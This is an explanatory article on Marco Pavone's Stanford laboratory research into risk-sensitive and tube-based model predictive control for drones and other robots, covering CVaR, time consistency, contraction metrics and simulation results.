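# Marco Pavone's research on risk-sensitive and robust model predictive control

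## Predictive control under uncertainty and the work of Pavone's laboratory

Marco Pavone is an engineer who works on robots, spacecraft and self-driving vehicles. He directs the Autonomous Systems Laboratory (ASL) at Stanford University. Since 2013 he and his collaborators have developed controllers, the programs that turn a robot's measurements into motor commands, for machines that face wind, modeling errors and other influences nobody can predict exactly. Much of this work builds on model predictive control (MPC), a method that repeatedly plans a short way ahead, applies the first part of the plan, and plans again from the newly measured state. Many of the laboratory's papers also include a theorem that guarantees how the robot will behave as long as certain assumptions hold.

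### Planning, acting and planning again

A small drone flying between trees in a gusty wind is a favorite test case of the laboratory. Singh, Majumdar and colleagues (2017), in *Robust online motion planning via contraction theory and convex optimization*, simulated a drone in a cluttered space with a cross-wind. They confined it to a vertical plane, so its state, the list of numbers that describes it, has six entries: two for position, one for tilt, and the rates at which those three change. The control input is whatever the controller may set, here the thrust of the rotors. Constraints are the limits a plan must respect, such as the maximum thrust and the positions of the trees. A disturbance is any influence the controller does not choose, here the wind and every mismatch between the real drone and its mathematical model.

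Stanford ASL's *Introduction to MPC, persistent feasibility* (2025), a set of slides for a course Pavone teaches, gives the method in its simplest form. At each instant the controller measures the state $x(t)$ and looks for the $N$ inputs that minimize the predicted cost:

$$J^*(x(t)) = \min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; p(x_N) + \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c(x_k, u_k)$$

subject to $x_0 = x(t)$, $x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k$, $x_k \in X$, $u_k \in U$ and $x_N \in X_f$.

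The function $c$ penalizes each step, typically by the squared distance from the target and the squared effort, and $p$ penalizes the state where the plan ends. The matrices $A$ and $B$ model how the drone moves. The sets $X$ and $U$ contain the permitted states and inputs, and every plan must end in the terminal set $X_f$. The horizon $N$ is the number of steps in each plan. For example, twenty steps of a tenth of a second cover two seconds of flight. The controller applies $u_0$, discards the other inputs and solves the whole problem again at the next time step.

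The course version of model predictive control has linear dynamics and constraint sets with flat faces and no holes. A drone flying among trees violates both conditions, because its tilt enters the equations nonlinearly and the trees make holes in the free space. The reasoning behind the guarantees is still easiest to follow in the simple version.

A drone that plans only two seconds ahead can speed toward a dead end, with each plan meeting every constraint until the wall comes within the horizon. By then the drone may be moving too fast to brake in time, and the optimization has no solution. In the slides, the program then reports that the problem is infeasible and stops, which would leave a drone in flight without a new plan. Recursive feasibility, which Pavone's course calls persistent feasibility, rules this out. It means that if a plan meeting all constraints exists now, one will exist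 at every later planning step.

The usual way to guarantee persistent feasibility is through the terminal set $X_f$. Suppose $X_f$ is control invariant, meaning that from any state inside it some permitted input keeps the state inside. For a drone, hovering in clear air is an example. Stanford ASL's *Persistent feasibility of MPC (cont’d), stability of MPC, and explicit MPC* (2025) proves that this condition is enough. The current plan ends inside $X_f$, so at the next step the controller can reuse the $N-1$ inputs it has not yet applied and append one that keeps the drone in $X_f$. This plan meets every constraint, so the new problem has at least one solution.

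Feasibility alone does not bring the drone to its target, because it could circle a tree forever without breaking a constraint. Stability is the further property that the state settles at the target and stays close to it after small upsets. Engineers usually prove it with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after each step, much as friction drains the energy of a swinging pendulum. In MPC the optimal cost $J^*$ can play this part. The designer chooses $p$ so that, anywhere in $X_f$, some permitted input stays in the set and lowers $p$ by at least the cost of the step. The patched plan then costs no more than the old plan minus the step already taken:

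$$J^*(x(1)) \le J^*(x(0)) - c(x(0), u_0).$$

Engineers sometimes leave out the terminal set and rely on a well-chosen terminal cost. This can work in practice, but they may lose the guarantee.

Both proofs assume that, after the first input, the drone is exactly where the model predicted. If a gust pushes it elsewhere, the rest of the old plan starts from the wrong place. Because the optimal path past a tree tends to pass very close to it, even a small displacement can put the drone on a collision course. Replanning from a new measurement helps, often a great deal, but the proofs no longer apply. *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) starts from the observation that classic MPC has no systematic way to handle disturbances and model errors.

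### Three established treatments of uncertainty

In *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control*, Singh, Chow and colleagues (2017) sorted other researchers' earlier attempts to fill the gap into three families and found a fault in each.

Min-max control picks the plan with the lowest cost under the worst possible disturbance. For the drone, this means assuming the strongest gust will always blow in the most harmful direction. Singh and colleagues object that this sequence of gusts determines the whole plan even though its probability may be arbitrarily small. The drone therefore takes long detours around gaps it could nearly always fly through. Chow and Pavone raise a more basic problem. In some environments no plan is safe against every disturbance, and a worst-case method then gives the designer no way to trade caution against the risk of having no plan.

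Tube methods split the work between a planner and a tracking controller. The planner ignores the wind and computes a nominal trajectory, the path the drone would follow without any disturbance. The tracking controller pushes the drone back toward that path whenever it drifts. If disturbances stay below an assumed bound, the drone stays inside a tube around the nominal path, so the planner only has to keep the whole tube clear of the trees. It does so by tightening the constraints, in effect treating the trees as wider than they are. *Tube-Certified Trajectory Tracking for Nonlinear Systems With Robust Control Contraction Metrics* (2021) reports a tube radius of 0.32 meters for a simulated quadrotor in wind that could accelerate it by up to 1 m/s². The radius grows in proportion to the assumed wind, so a designer who wants to cover twice that wind has to rule out every gap narrower than about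 1.3 meters, before allowing for the size of the drone. Singh and colleagues object that these tightened constraints bring back much the same conservatism as min-max control.

They did not regard this as a reason to abandon tubes. Singh, Majumdar and Pavone published their first tube paper in the same year. When a collision is unacceptable, staying farther from obstacles may be well worth the longer flight.

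Stochastic methods give each disturbance a probability and minimize the expected cost, but an average can hide a rare disaster. Suppose flying a drone through a gap costs 10 units in 99 cases out of 100 and 1,000 units, for a crash, in the remaining one. The expected cost is 19.9, so the controller chooses the gap over a detour that always costs 25. If a crash counted as 10,000 units, it would choose the detour. Utility functions make a similar correction by magnifying large losses before averaging. Singh and colleagues object that even slight caution about moderate costs then becomes unrealistically extreme caution about large ones, and that rare catastrophes are still averaged with the many safe outcomes.

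The alternative they favor is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which at level α is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. In the example, with α at 5 percent, the gap has a CVaR of 208, while the detour's is still 25. Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary average, and an α near 0 approaches the worst case, so adjusting α moves the controller between stochastic and min-max control.

### What a guarantee can mean

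When a paper on control under uncertainty describes a controller as safe or stable, the word can stand for quite different promises.

The strictest guarantee covers every disturbance in a known set. Singh and Majumdar give this guarantee for their tubes. If the disturbance stays within its bound, the state is certain to stay inside the tube. The guarantee therefore depends on the bound holding. In the 2021 quadrotor study, a disturbance with a limit six times the assumed one drove the tracking error beyond the theoretical tube. This does not contradict the theorem, which does not cover such winds. The study presents the result as a sign that the tube was not very conservative, meaning that it had little slack.

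A weaker guarantee is that the drone will avoid all trees with at least a stated probability, such as 99 percent per flight. The designer can then disregard freak gusts, but needs a probability distribution for the wind, or samples of wind that resemble what the drone will meet. The guarantee does not limit how bad the other 1 percent of flights can be. It also matters whether the probability applies to each step or to the whole flight, because a drone that is safe with probability 0.99 at each of 200 independent steps gets through all of them only about 13 percent of the time.

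Other theorems bound a risk-weighted average. Singh and colleagues use a small example to show how this differs from a guarantee about the ordinary average. In their system, the squared distance from the target shrinks by half with probability 0.2 and grows by a tenth with probability 0.8. It falls by 2 percent a step on average, so the system is stable in the ordinary mean-square sense. But the system fails the test when every step is judged by CVaR at level 0.5, because the worst half of the outcomes consists entirely of the growing case and the risk-weighted distance rises by a tenth each time. After fifty steps, the ordinary average has dropped to 36 percent of its starting value, while the risk-weighted figure has risen more than a hundredfold. The stricter test reflects a real risk, since growth is the more likely outcome at every step. However, the risk-weighted figure describes a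 run of fifty growing steps, which has a probability of about 1 in 70,000. Moderate caution applied at every step can therefore compound into something close to worst-case analysis.

A single controller can provide more than one of these guarantees. Singh and colleagues' controller satisfies its constraints under every disturbance in the model and is stable in the risk-weighted sense. However, the model assumes that each disturbance comes from a finite list, with known probabilities that depend neither on earlier disturbances nor on what the drone does, whereas real gusts tend to come in clusters. (Singh and colleagues sketch an extension for probabilities that change over time.) The disturbance also acts by altering the matrices $A$ and $B$, so it has no effect when the drone is at the target with zero input. The theorem therefore does not cover a gust that pushes a hovering drone away from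 its target.

Even the simple guarantee in the course slides assumes that the controller measures the full state exactly. A drone that misjudges its position from camera images can hit a tree even when its estimated position satisfies every constraint.

### Pavone, his collaborators and three lines of work

Pavone came from Sicily to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he received a doctorate in aeronautics and astronautics in 2010. According to his Stanford University faculty profile, *Marco Pavone*, he then worked as a research technologist in the robotics section of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory before moving to Stanford, where he founded the ASL. He is now a professor there and vice president of autonomous systems and physical AI research at the chip company NVIDIA, according to the company's biography, *Marco Pavone*. In a 2026 interview that the Italian research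 institute AI4I summarized, he described his goal as robots that act safely even in conditions their designers did not anticipate. None of the guarantees above can achieve this by itself, because each covers only the conditions included in the model.

Pavone began his risk-sensitive research with Yinlam Chow, then a Stanford doctoral student. At the 2013 American Control Conference, they presented a way to limit risk in multi-step decisions while keeping judgments of risk from contradicting each other over time, a requirement known as time consistency. They applied the idea to MPC in 2014. Sumeet Singh, another doctoral student, led the 2017 extension that added constraints on states and inputs, which appeared in a journal in 2019. In 2024, Thomas Lew, whose doctorate Pavone supervised with Riccardo Bonalli, introduced a sampling method for planning risk-averse trajectories.

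Singh also led the work on tubes with Anirudha Majumdar, who had come to the laboratory from MIT as a postdoctoral researcher. Tube methods for nonlinear systems already existed, but their 2017 paper with Pavone and Jean-Jacques Slotine of MIT introduced a new way to build the tubes, using convex optimization and contraction theory, which studies when a system's trajectories converge toward one another. Lew, Bonalli and Pavone later worked on computing reachable sets, which contain every state a system could be in at a given time, from any allowed initial state and under any allowed disturbance. Pavone's page in the dblp bibliography dates the journal version to 2025.

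The laboratory began using learned models in 2018, when James Harrison, Apoorva Sharma and Pavone published a method for updating a model from data while the robot runs. Rohan Sinha, still a doctoral student of Pavone's in 2026, has focused on what a robot should do in situations unlike those in its training data. In 2025 Somrita Banerjee, Abhishek Cauligi and Pavone reported flight tests of learning-based trajectory planning on Astrobee, a free-flying robot aboard the International Space Station.

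## Risk-sensitive predictive control, 2013 to 2024

Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, show that capping the variance of a planner's total cost, a simple way to make it cautious, can backfire. In their two-stage example, a robot's first-stage cost is either 0 or 10, with equal probability. If its second-stage cost is always 10, the total is 10 or 20 and the variance is 25. If it instead chooses a second-stage cost of 20 when the first was 0, and 10 otherwise, the total is always 20 and the variance is zero. Requiring a variance below 25 forces the robot into this wasteful policy. After a first-stage cost of 0, it incurs 10 extra units just to keep its total uniform, though replanning at that point would avoid them.

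### Judgments that contradict each other

Risk measures designed more carefully than variance can also fail. An example in Chow and Pavone's 2014 paper works like two tosses of the same biased coin. The probability of heads, $p$, is unknown but is either 0.4 or 0.6. The cost is 100 if the tosses differ and zero if they match. The risk is the higher of the expected costs under the two values of $p$.

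After a first toss of heads, the tosses differ with probability $1-p$, so the worse value of $p$ is 0.4 and the risk is 60. After tails, they differ with probability $p$, so the worse value is 0.6 and the risk is again 60. Before the first toss, the probability of a mismatch is $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.48 for both values, so the risk is only 48. If the controller can opt out for a fixed fee of 50, it declines before the first toss because 48 is less than 50. After the toss, the fee looks better however the coin lands, because the risk is then 60.

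Time consistency rules out such reversals. If one prospect ranks as less risky than another in every state tomorrow, and costs the same today, it must also rank as less risky today. The coin example breaks this rule because the early assessment holds $p$ fixed for both tosses, while the later ones use 0.4 after heads and 0.6 after tails. Working backward removes the contradiction. Replacing the second toss with its risk, which is 60 on both branches, and then assessing the first toss gives an overall risk of 60. But this is too pessimistic for a coin with a fixed $p$, since the expected cost before the first toss is 48 for either value of $p$.

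CVaR of the total cost has the same defect. In another of Chow and Pavone's examples, with α = 2/3, a plan exceeds the risk limit today even though it will meet the limit in every state that can arise tomorrow.

### Coherent risk measures and CVaR

The laboratory's controllers build on coherent risk measures, which mathematicians introduced in finance in 1999. Such a measure $\rho$ turns an uncertain cost $Z$ into one number and obeys four axioms:

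- Monotonicity: if $Z \le W$ in every outcome, then $\rho(Z) \le \rho(W)$.
- Translation invariance: adding a certain cost $a$ adds exactly $a$ to the risk, so $\rho(Z+a) = \rho(Z)+a$.
- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(\lambda Z) = \lambda\rho(Z)$ for every $\lambda \ge 0$.
- Subadditivity: $\rho(Z+W) \le \rho(Z)+\rho(W)$.

CVaR obeys all four. Its formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_y \left( y + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E[\max(Z-y,\,0)] \right).$$

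The minimizing $y$ is the threshold for the worst fraction α of outcomes, and the second term adds the average amount by which those outcomes exceed $y$.

When the list of outcomes is finite, every coherent measure also has a dual form:

$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{U}} E_q[Z].$$

The risk is the expected cost under the worst probability distribution $q$ in a fixed set $\mathcal{U}$. For CVaR, $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution that gives outcome $j$ a probability of at most $p_j/\alpha$, where $p_j$ is its nominal probability. In the earlier drone example, with $\alpha$ at 5 percent, the worst distribution raises the probability of a crash from 1 to 20 percent, so the CVaR is $0.2 \times 1{,}000 + 0.8 \times 10 = 208$. Lowering $\alpha$ therefore also protects against errors in the nominal probabilities. Here, the expected cost is at most 208 for any true crash probability up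 to 20 percent.

### Do the axioms suit robots?

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, defend the axioms with a thought experiment. A certification agency makes every robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the damage the robot may do, and the risk is the size of the deposit. A robot that costs less in every outcome should not need a larger deposit, which gives monotonicity. Positive homogeneity means that changing the currency rescales the deposit by the same factor as the costs. Subadditivity means that two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other fails.

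They add two axioms. Comonotone additivity requires that when two costs always rise and fall together, the deposit for their sum equals the sum of their deposits, since neither cost can offset the other. Law invariance requires equal deposits for costs with the same probability distribution. The measures that satisfy all six axioms are exactly the weighted averages of CVaR at different levels, with the ordinary average and the worst case as extremes.

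Popular alternative measures of risk can favor the worse of two options. Suppose four disturbances are equally likely, and one controller incurs costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 under them while another incurs 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse, but its mean plus variance is 3.75 against 3.44, so a robot that minimizes this score picks the second. Value-at-risk, the smallest threshold that the cost exceeds with probability at most α, ignores how far the cost exceeds that threshold. Majumdar and Pavone compare costs of 1, 2 and 3 with costs of 1, 1.99 and ten billion, each with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. At α = 0.3, value-at-risk favors the gamble that can cost ten billion. A limit on the probability of failure also ignores the size of the failure, although Majumdar and Pavone accept such limits for yes-or-no events like collisions.

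Much of the argument depends on the deposit story, which fits some robots poorly. It requires costs in money, whereas the laboratory's predictive controllers minimize abstract quadratic penalties on state and effort. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that subadditivity and comonotone additivity make sense for low-level control. A humanoid robot may incur one penalty for leaning and another for looking away from its target, but it cannot do the two tasks separately, so it is unclear what the sum of the separate risks would mean. Positive homogeneity is also doubtful, since a loss ten times larger can bankrupt an owner who could have absorbed the original. The axioms also leave the choice of α to the designer.

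### A controller with nested risk

To make the assessment time-consistent, Singh and colleagues apply a coherent measure one step at a time and nest the results. If $Z_k$ is the cost of step $k$, the risk of the whole plan is

$$\rho_{0,N} = Z_0 + \rho\big(Z_1 + \rho(Z_2 + \dots + \rho(Z_N)\dots)\big).$$

This is the backward calculation that fixed the coin example. In 2010, the operations researcher Andrzej Ruszczyński proved that, under weak conditions, every time-consistent measure has this form.

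The controller handles linear systems that switch at random among $L$ modes. At each step, mode $j$ occurs with known probability $p_j$, and the state then moves to $A_j x_k + B_j u_k$. One example is a machine whose response changes when a part sticks or comes loose. The penalty for each step is $x^\top Q x + u^\top R u$, where $Q$ weights distance from the target and $R$ weights control effort.

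Most of the safety work happens offline. The designer looks for a simple backup law $u = Fx$, an ellipsoid around the target to serve as the terminal set, and a matrix $P$ that defines the terminal cost $x^\top P x$. Under the backup law, the state must stay in the ellipsoid and respect the constraints whichever mode occurs. The terminal cost must also satisfy

$$\sum_{j=1}^{L} q_j (A_j + B_j F)^\top P (A_j + B_j F) - P + Q + F^\top R F \prec 0$$

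for every corner $q$ of the set $\mathcal{U}$. The symbol $\prec 0$ means that the matrix on the left is negative definite. In words, a step under the backup law must lower the terminal cost by more than the step itself costs, even under the worst probabilities in the set. Checking the corners is enough because $\mathcal{U}$ has flat faces and the expected cost is linear in $q$.

The unknowns $P$ and $F$ multiply each other in this condition, so problems of this type are very hard in general. Singh and colleagues change variables to turn the condition into linear matrix inequalities, and a semidefinite program (a convex optimization over matrices) can then search for the largest suitable ellipsoid. The new inequalities for the ellipsoid and the constraints are sufficient but not necessary, so the program may miss a larger terminal set. It may also find no solution. Chow and Pavone generated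 100 random systems with five states, two inputs and three modes, and 83 met the stability condition.

Online, the controller plans over a scenario tree that branches into $L$ possible futures at every step. It chooses a separate input for each node, so the plan specifies what to do after every sequence of modes. With the terminal ingredients fixed, finding the inputs that minimize the nested risk is a convex problem. The controller applies the input at the root, measures the new state and builds a new tree.

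The proof of recursive feasibility extends the patched plan of ordinary MPC to every branch. Whatever mode occurs, the rest of the old plan is still available, and the backup law supplies the missing last step. For stability, the optimal nested risk serves as a Lyapunov function. Write $r_k$ for the nested risk, judged at the start, of the squared distance from the target after $k$ steps. Singh and colleagues prove that

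$$r_k \le c\,\lambda^k\,r_0$$

for some constants $c \ge 0$ and $0 \le \lambda < 1$, from every starting state for which the first planning problem has a solution. This risk therefore shrinks exponentially.

Because the constraints hold for every sequence of modes, the controller accounts for risk only in the cost. Raising α makes the controller give less weight to high-cost outcomes but never lets it violate a constraint to lower the cost. Wrong mode probabilities therefore cannot invalidate the feasibility guarantee, although a mode missing from the list can.

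### How demanding the stability test is

The small system described earlier, in which $x^2$ is multiplied by 0.5 with probability 0.2 and by 1.1 with probability 0.8, is stable on average but fails the nested test at α = 0.5. Singh and colleagues prove the failure using a distribution in the dual set under which $x^2$ grows by a factor of 1.0455 per step on average. This distribution is milder than the worst one in the set, which makes growth certain.

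The system also fails the test at much weaker settings. For α above 0.8 the factor is $0.5 + 0.48/\alpha$, which falls below 1 only when α exceeds 0.96, so disregarding the best 4 percent of outcomes at each step is enough to fail. Yet $x^2$ tends to zero with probability 1 even when the system fails the test, because the average logarithm of the factor is negative. A typical path shrinks by about 6 percent a step.

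### Simulations and limits

Chow and Pavone's 2014 simulations used an earlier version without constraints. Its risk measure was the mean plus a weight $c$ times the average overshoot above the mean. Over 100 runs per setting, raising $c$ from 0 to 1 increased the mean cost from 3.00 to 3.61 but cut the standard deviation from 0.42 to 0.13. Singh and colleagues found a similar trade-off with CVaR on a constrained system with two states and three modes. Lowering α raised the mean cumulative cost but reduced its 0.99 quantile, which only 1 percent of runs exceed.

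Computing time is a serious obstacle because it rises steeply with the horizon. For random systems with six modes and five states, the mean solve time per step was 0.02 seconds at a horizon of 2 (7 control nodes in the tree), 0.15 seconds at 3 (43 nodes) and 1.84 seconds at 4 (259 nodes). At a horizon of 5 (1,555 nodes), each step took 54.73 seconds on a laptop. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend the method for systems whose modes change slowly, which excludes a drone in gusty wind.

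Nested CVaR is also hard to interpret, as Majumdar and Pavone concede. It generally differs from the CVaR of the total cost, which a designer is more likely to have in mind when choosing α. Each level of nesting can multiply a path's probability by up to $1/\alpha$. Over four random steps with α at 0.5, the worst paths can be weighted at 16 times their nominal probability, as in a CVaR of the total cost at a level of about 6 percent.

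Singh and colleagues acknowledge that, even with nesting, the running controller is not necessarily time-consistent over an unlimited period, because it replans over a horizon that keeps moving forward. Each plan is consistent within its own horizon, but the next plan extends one step further, which may change how the options rank. The controller only approximates the consistent solution of the infinite-horizon problem, which weakens the case for accepting the drawbacks of nesting.

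### Risk in the constraints

*Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (Lew, Bonalli and Pavone, 2023; journal version 2024) takes nearly the opposite approach, minimizing the expected cost and putting CVaR in the constraints. The method allows nonlinear dynamics, and the uncertainty may include both continual disturbances, such as gusts, and quantities that stay fixed during a flight, such as payload mass.

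Let $G(x(t), \xi)$ measure how badly the state violates the constraints at time $t$, given uncertain parameters $\xi$. For a drone it could be the negative of the distance to the nearest obstacle. The planner requires

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\Big( \sup_{0 \le t \le T} G(x(t), \xi) \Big) \le 0.$$

The supremum gives the value at the worst moment of the whole trajectory. Meeting this condition keeps the probability of any violation between takeoff and time $T$ at or below α, which a separate limit at each instant would not do. However, the condition measures risk once, from the start, without nesting, so it lacks the time consistency that motivated the earlier controllers.

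To solve the problem, the planner draws $M$ random samples of the disturbances and parameters and simulates the trajectory that one shared sequence of inputs would produce under each. Sample average approximation replaces every expectation with the average over these samples:

$$y + \frac{1}{\alpha M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \max\Big( \sup_t G(x^i(t), \xi^i) - y,\; 0 \Big) \le 0.$$

The optimizer chooses $y$ along with the inputs. One extra variable per sample turns the CVaR condition into a set of smooth constraints, and sequential convex programming then solves a series of convex approximations. If the constraint instead limited the number of colliding samples directly, that number would jump whenever another sample hit an obstacle, and a gradient-based optimizer would have no useful gradient to follow. Because all samples share the same inputs, computing time grows roughly in proportion to $M$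 and avoids the rapid growth of a scenario tree.

Lew and colleagues prove that as $M$ grows without limit, the optimal solutions of the sampled problem converge with probability 1 to those of the original. The proof assumes smooth enough dynamics and constraints and a finite number of control parameters. It concerns exact optima, whereas sequential convex programming may settle on a local one. For finite samples, they show that the true CVaR exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\beta$, once

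$$M \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\left( \tilde{C} + \bar{h}\sqrt{2\log(1/\beta)} \right)^2,$$

where $\tilde{C}$ and $\bar{h}$ are constants of the problem. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many samples. Lew and colleagues call the bound conservative and rely on simulations to show that far fewer samples suffice.

In one simulation, a drone carries a payload of unknown mass past three obstacles of uncertain shape. The comparison method approximates the state as Gaussian and splits the permitted risk among time steps and obstacles, ignoring correlations between them. Each figure is the median of 30 runs with 50 samples, checked against 10,000 new samples.

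| α | Violations, sampling | Cost, sampling | Violations, Gaussian | Cost, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1% | 76.6 | 1.3% | 69.9 |
| 10% | 5.6% | 54.0 | 2.3% | 61.8 |
| 20% | 8.4% | 48.3 | 3.9% | 54.5 |
| 30% | 11.7% | 46.0 | 6.0% | 50.7 |

A planner that ignored uncertainty had a cost of only 31.4 but violated the constraints in 73.8 percent of cases. Lew and colleagues describe the Gaussian method as overly conservative, and at α = 10 percent and above it does have a higher cost because it is safer than required. At 5 percent, however, it had a lower cost than their method and was also safer. The small number of samples may be one reason, since the worst 5 percent of 50 trajectories is only 2.5.

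The same problem appears in a simulation of a car that must keep its distance from a pedestrian. With 50 samples, α = 1 percent and α = 2 percent both require every sampled trajectory to be safe, so the results were almost identical, with costs of 56.3 and 56.1 and violation rates of 0.2 and 0.3 percent. Ignoring uncertainty led to violations in 53.1 percent of cases. In a third simulation, a one-legged robot jumped as far as it could over ground with unknown friction. When it planned for average friction, it slipped half the time. At α = 5 percent, it slipped in 0.5 percent of cases but jumped about half as far.

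These tests evaluate single plans, and the theorems do not guarantee that a feasible plan will still exist after replanning. Lew and colleagues estimate that the drone could replan 30 times a second with 30 samples, if each calculation started from the previous plan and ran for one iteration.

### Learning what the probabilities leave out

Singh's controller needs the mode probabilities, and Lew's planner needs samples from the right distribution. Li, Lin and colleagues, who work outside Pavone's laboratory, relax part of this requirement in *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* (2025). Their controller learns unknown physical parameters while it runs, but it still assumes a known noise distribution and averages over it. Li, Lin and colleagues cite earlier studies by other researchers for systems that switch modes with unknown probabilities,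 which Singh and colleagues did not address.

After each measurement, the controller updates its probabilities for the parameter values and forms a set that should contain the true one. It then minimizes the expected cost under the worst value in that set. The set can shrink over time but never grow. To keep the calculation manageable, Li and colleagues nest a separate worst case at each step of the plan. The worst value can therefore change during a plan, even when the parameter is constant, like the mass of a rigid pole. This makes the controller too cautious, just as nesting raised 48 to 60 in the coin example, but here the excess caution fades as the set shrinks.

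Li and colleagues prove that the system eventually settles at its target with probability 1 if the learning converges on the true parameters. The learning converges only if the robot's movements reveal enough about those parameters, which the controller does not ensure. Li and colleagues also assume recursive feasibility, which Singh and colleagues had proved for a narrower class of systems.

In 50 simulated runs, the controller had to swing up and balance a pole of unknown mass and length on a cart. It achieved a lower average cost than controllers that used the mean parameter estimate, averaged over the estimates, or planned with a tube. The tube controller had the highest cost but broke the limit on the pole's angle least often.

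## Robust planning with tubes, 2017 to 2025

Suppose a robot drives along a corridor and each step adds at most 0.1 meters to its position error. Without feedback, ten steps can add up to a full meter. Now suppose a tracking controller halves the existing error at every step:

$$e_{k+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e_k + w_k, \qquad |w_k| \le 0.1.$$

An error of 0.2 meters shrinks to 0.1 and can then grow back to 0.2 at most. A robot that starts with no error therefore stays within 0.2 meters of its nominal path, however far it drives. The strip within that distance of the path is called the tube. Planning the path at least 0.2 meters from every wall is enough to prevent a collision.

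### From a corridor to a drone

The corridor example is easy because the error shrinks at the same rate everywhere. A drone's thrust tilts with the drone, so the same correction has different effects at different tilts, and the size of the tube can depend on the maneuver. One common workaround is to linearize the equations and treat the resulting error as an extra disturbance, which makes the tube wider than necessary. Another is to bound how fast nearby trajectories can separate, but that bound grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

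Before the Stanford work, Majumdar and Russ Tedrake had developed funnel libraries. A funnel is a region around one trajectory that the state cannot leave while disturbances stay within their bound. Funnels for a set of maneuvers are computed in advance, and the robot then strings together funnels that avoid the obstacles it meets. Each guarantee covers only one maneuver, so the robot is limited to the maneuvers in the library. Shifting the funnels to new starting positions adds some variety, but Singh and colleagues argued in their 2017 tube paper that a fixed library may still contain no sequence that fits through a tight, unfamiliar space. They wanted a single tube that would be valid around any trajectory a planner might produce.

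### One tube for any trajectory

Contraction theory makes this possible because it compares trajectories with each other. A chain of tiny links can join the planned state to the actual state. If feedback makes every possible link shrink at rate $\lambda$, the whole chain shrinks at that rate, whichever trajectory the planner chose.

Ordinary distance is a poor measure for this purpose. A drone that the wind has pushed sideways must tilt before it can return, so its tilt error must grow before its position error can shrink. A control contraction metric (CCM) weights the different errors so that their combined size can always decrease. At state $x$, it gives a small displacement $\delta$ the squared length $\delta^\top M(x)\,\delta$, where $M(x)$ is a positive definite matrix that may vary with the state. The main condition on $M$ is that displacements whose length the inputs cannot directly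 change must already shrink at rate $\lambda$. For all others, suitable feedback can reduce the length.

This condition must hold at infinitely many states. Sum-of-squares optimization enforces it at all of them at once by restricting the search to polynomials and requiring the relevant expression to be a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. The search then becomes a semidefinite program, like the one for the terminal ingredients of the risk-sensitive controller.

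Singh, Landry and colleagues expanded the 2017 paper with full proofs and flight tests in *Robust Feedback Motion Planning via Contraction Theory* (2019); the journal version appeared in 2023. For the planar drone, each program took about 40 seconds to solve, and they repeated the search over a range of $\lambda$ values to find a small tube. They replaced sines and cosines with polynomials of up to third order and calculated the final tube size on a grid of states. The computed certificate therefore strictly covers only a close approximation of the drone's equations.

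With the metric in hand, the size of the tube follows from a short calculation. Let $d(t)$ be the length of the shortest path between the planned and actual states, as the metric measures it. Feedback shrinks this distance at rate $\lambda$, while the disturbance can stretch it at a rate of at most $\alpha_w \bar{w}$:

$$\dot{d} \le -\lambda d + \alpha_w \bar{w}.$$

Solving this inequality gives

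$$d(t) \le d_0 e^{-\lambda t} + \bar{d}\,(1 - e^{-\lambda t}), \qquad \bar{d} = \frac{\alpha_w \bar{w}}{\lambda}.$$

Here $d_0$ is the initial distance, $\bar{w}$ is the assumed limit on the disturbance, and $\alpha_w$ is the largest factor by which the metric can magnify a disturbance. For example, with $\lambda = 1$, $\bar{d} = 0.2$ and $d_0 = 0.5$, the distance after two seconds is at most 0.24. A robot that starts within $\bar{d}$ of its plan stays within that distance.

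These distances combine errors in position, speed and tilt, so they are not in meters. The exact shape of the tube changes along the trajectory, which would slow down collision checks. Singh and colleagues therefore enclose it in an ellipsoid of fixed size. The planner can slide this ellipsoid along any candidate path and check whether it touches an obstacle.

### Planning and replanning with a margin

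Any ordinary motion planner can supply the nominal trajectory, provided it keeps the ellipsoid clear of obstacles and leaves some thrust unused for the tracking controller's corrections. For the planar drone, this reserve was 0.6 newtons, about 13 percent of the drone's weight.

During flight, the tracking controller repeatedly finds the geodesic, which is the shortest path between the planned and actual states under the metric. It then solves a quadratic program for the smallest correction that makes this path shrink at rate $\lambda$. The program has one linear constraint, so a formula gives the correction, which is zero if the path is already shrinking fast enough. The original CCM controller of Ian Manchester and Slotine had to enforce contraction in every direction, whereas this one acts only along the geodesic and often needs much less effort. Calculating the correction took about 3.5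 milliseconds in MATLAB.

The robot can follow its first plan to the end, or it can improve the plan along the way by solving an MPC problem that recalculates a short stretch of the nominal trajectory. The new stretch may start away from the robot's actual position, as long as the robot is inside the tube around that starting point, but it must end on the original plan. This end condition ensures recursive feasibility, because the robot can always finish the current stretch, still inside its tube, and continue along the original plan. The 2017 version fixed the time at which the new stretch had to rejoin the original plan, while the later version lets the optimizer choose it.

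The proof assumes that the original plan stays valid. When new obstacles appear, the algorithm calls the planner again, but the theorem does not guarantee that a new safe plan exists.

Singh and colleagues also showed how to use the time-varying bound instead of the fixed ellipsoid. If the robot is close to its plan at an update, the tube starts narrow and widens gradually. In simulation, this let the planar drone pass closer to an obstacle than the fixed tube would have allowed.

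### Simulated wind and real flights

The planar drone's tube measured 74 by 41 centimeters, compared with the drone's 50-centimeter wingspan. Singh and colleagues call this rather small, but the wind they assumed was weak, with an effective acceleration of at most 0.1 m/s². A hovering drone can offset a steady push of that strength by tilting about 0.6 degrees. In the simulation, the drone flew through dense obstacles while the wind kept changing direction. It updated its plan once a second, and each update took 0.35 seconds on average.

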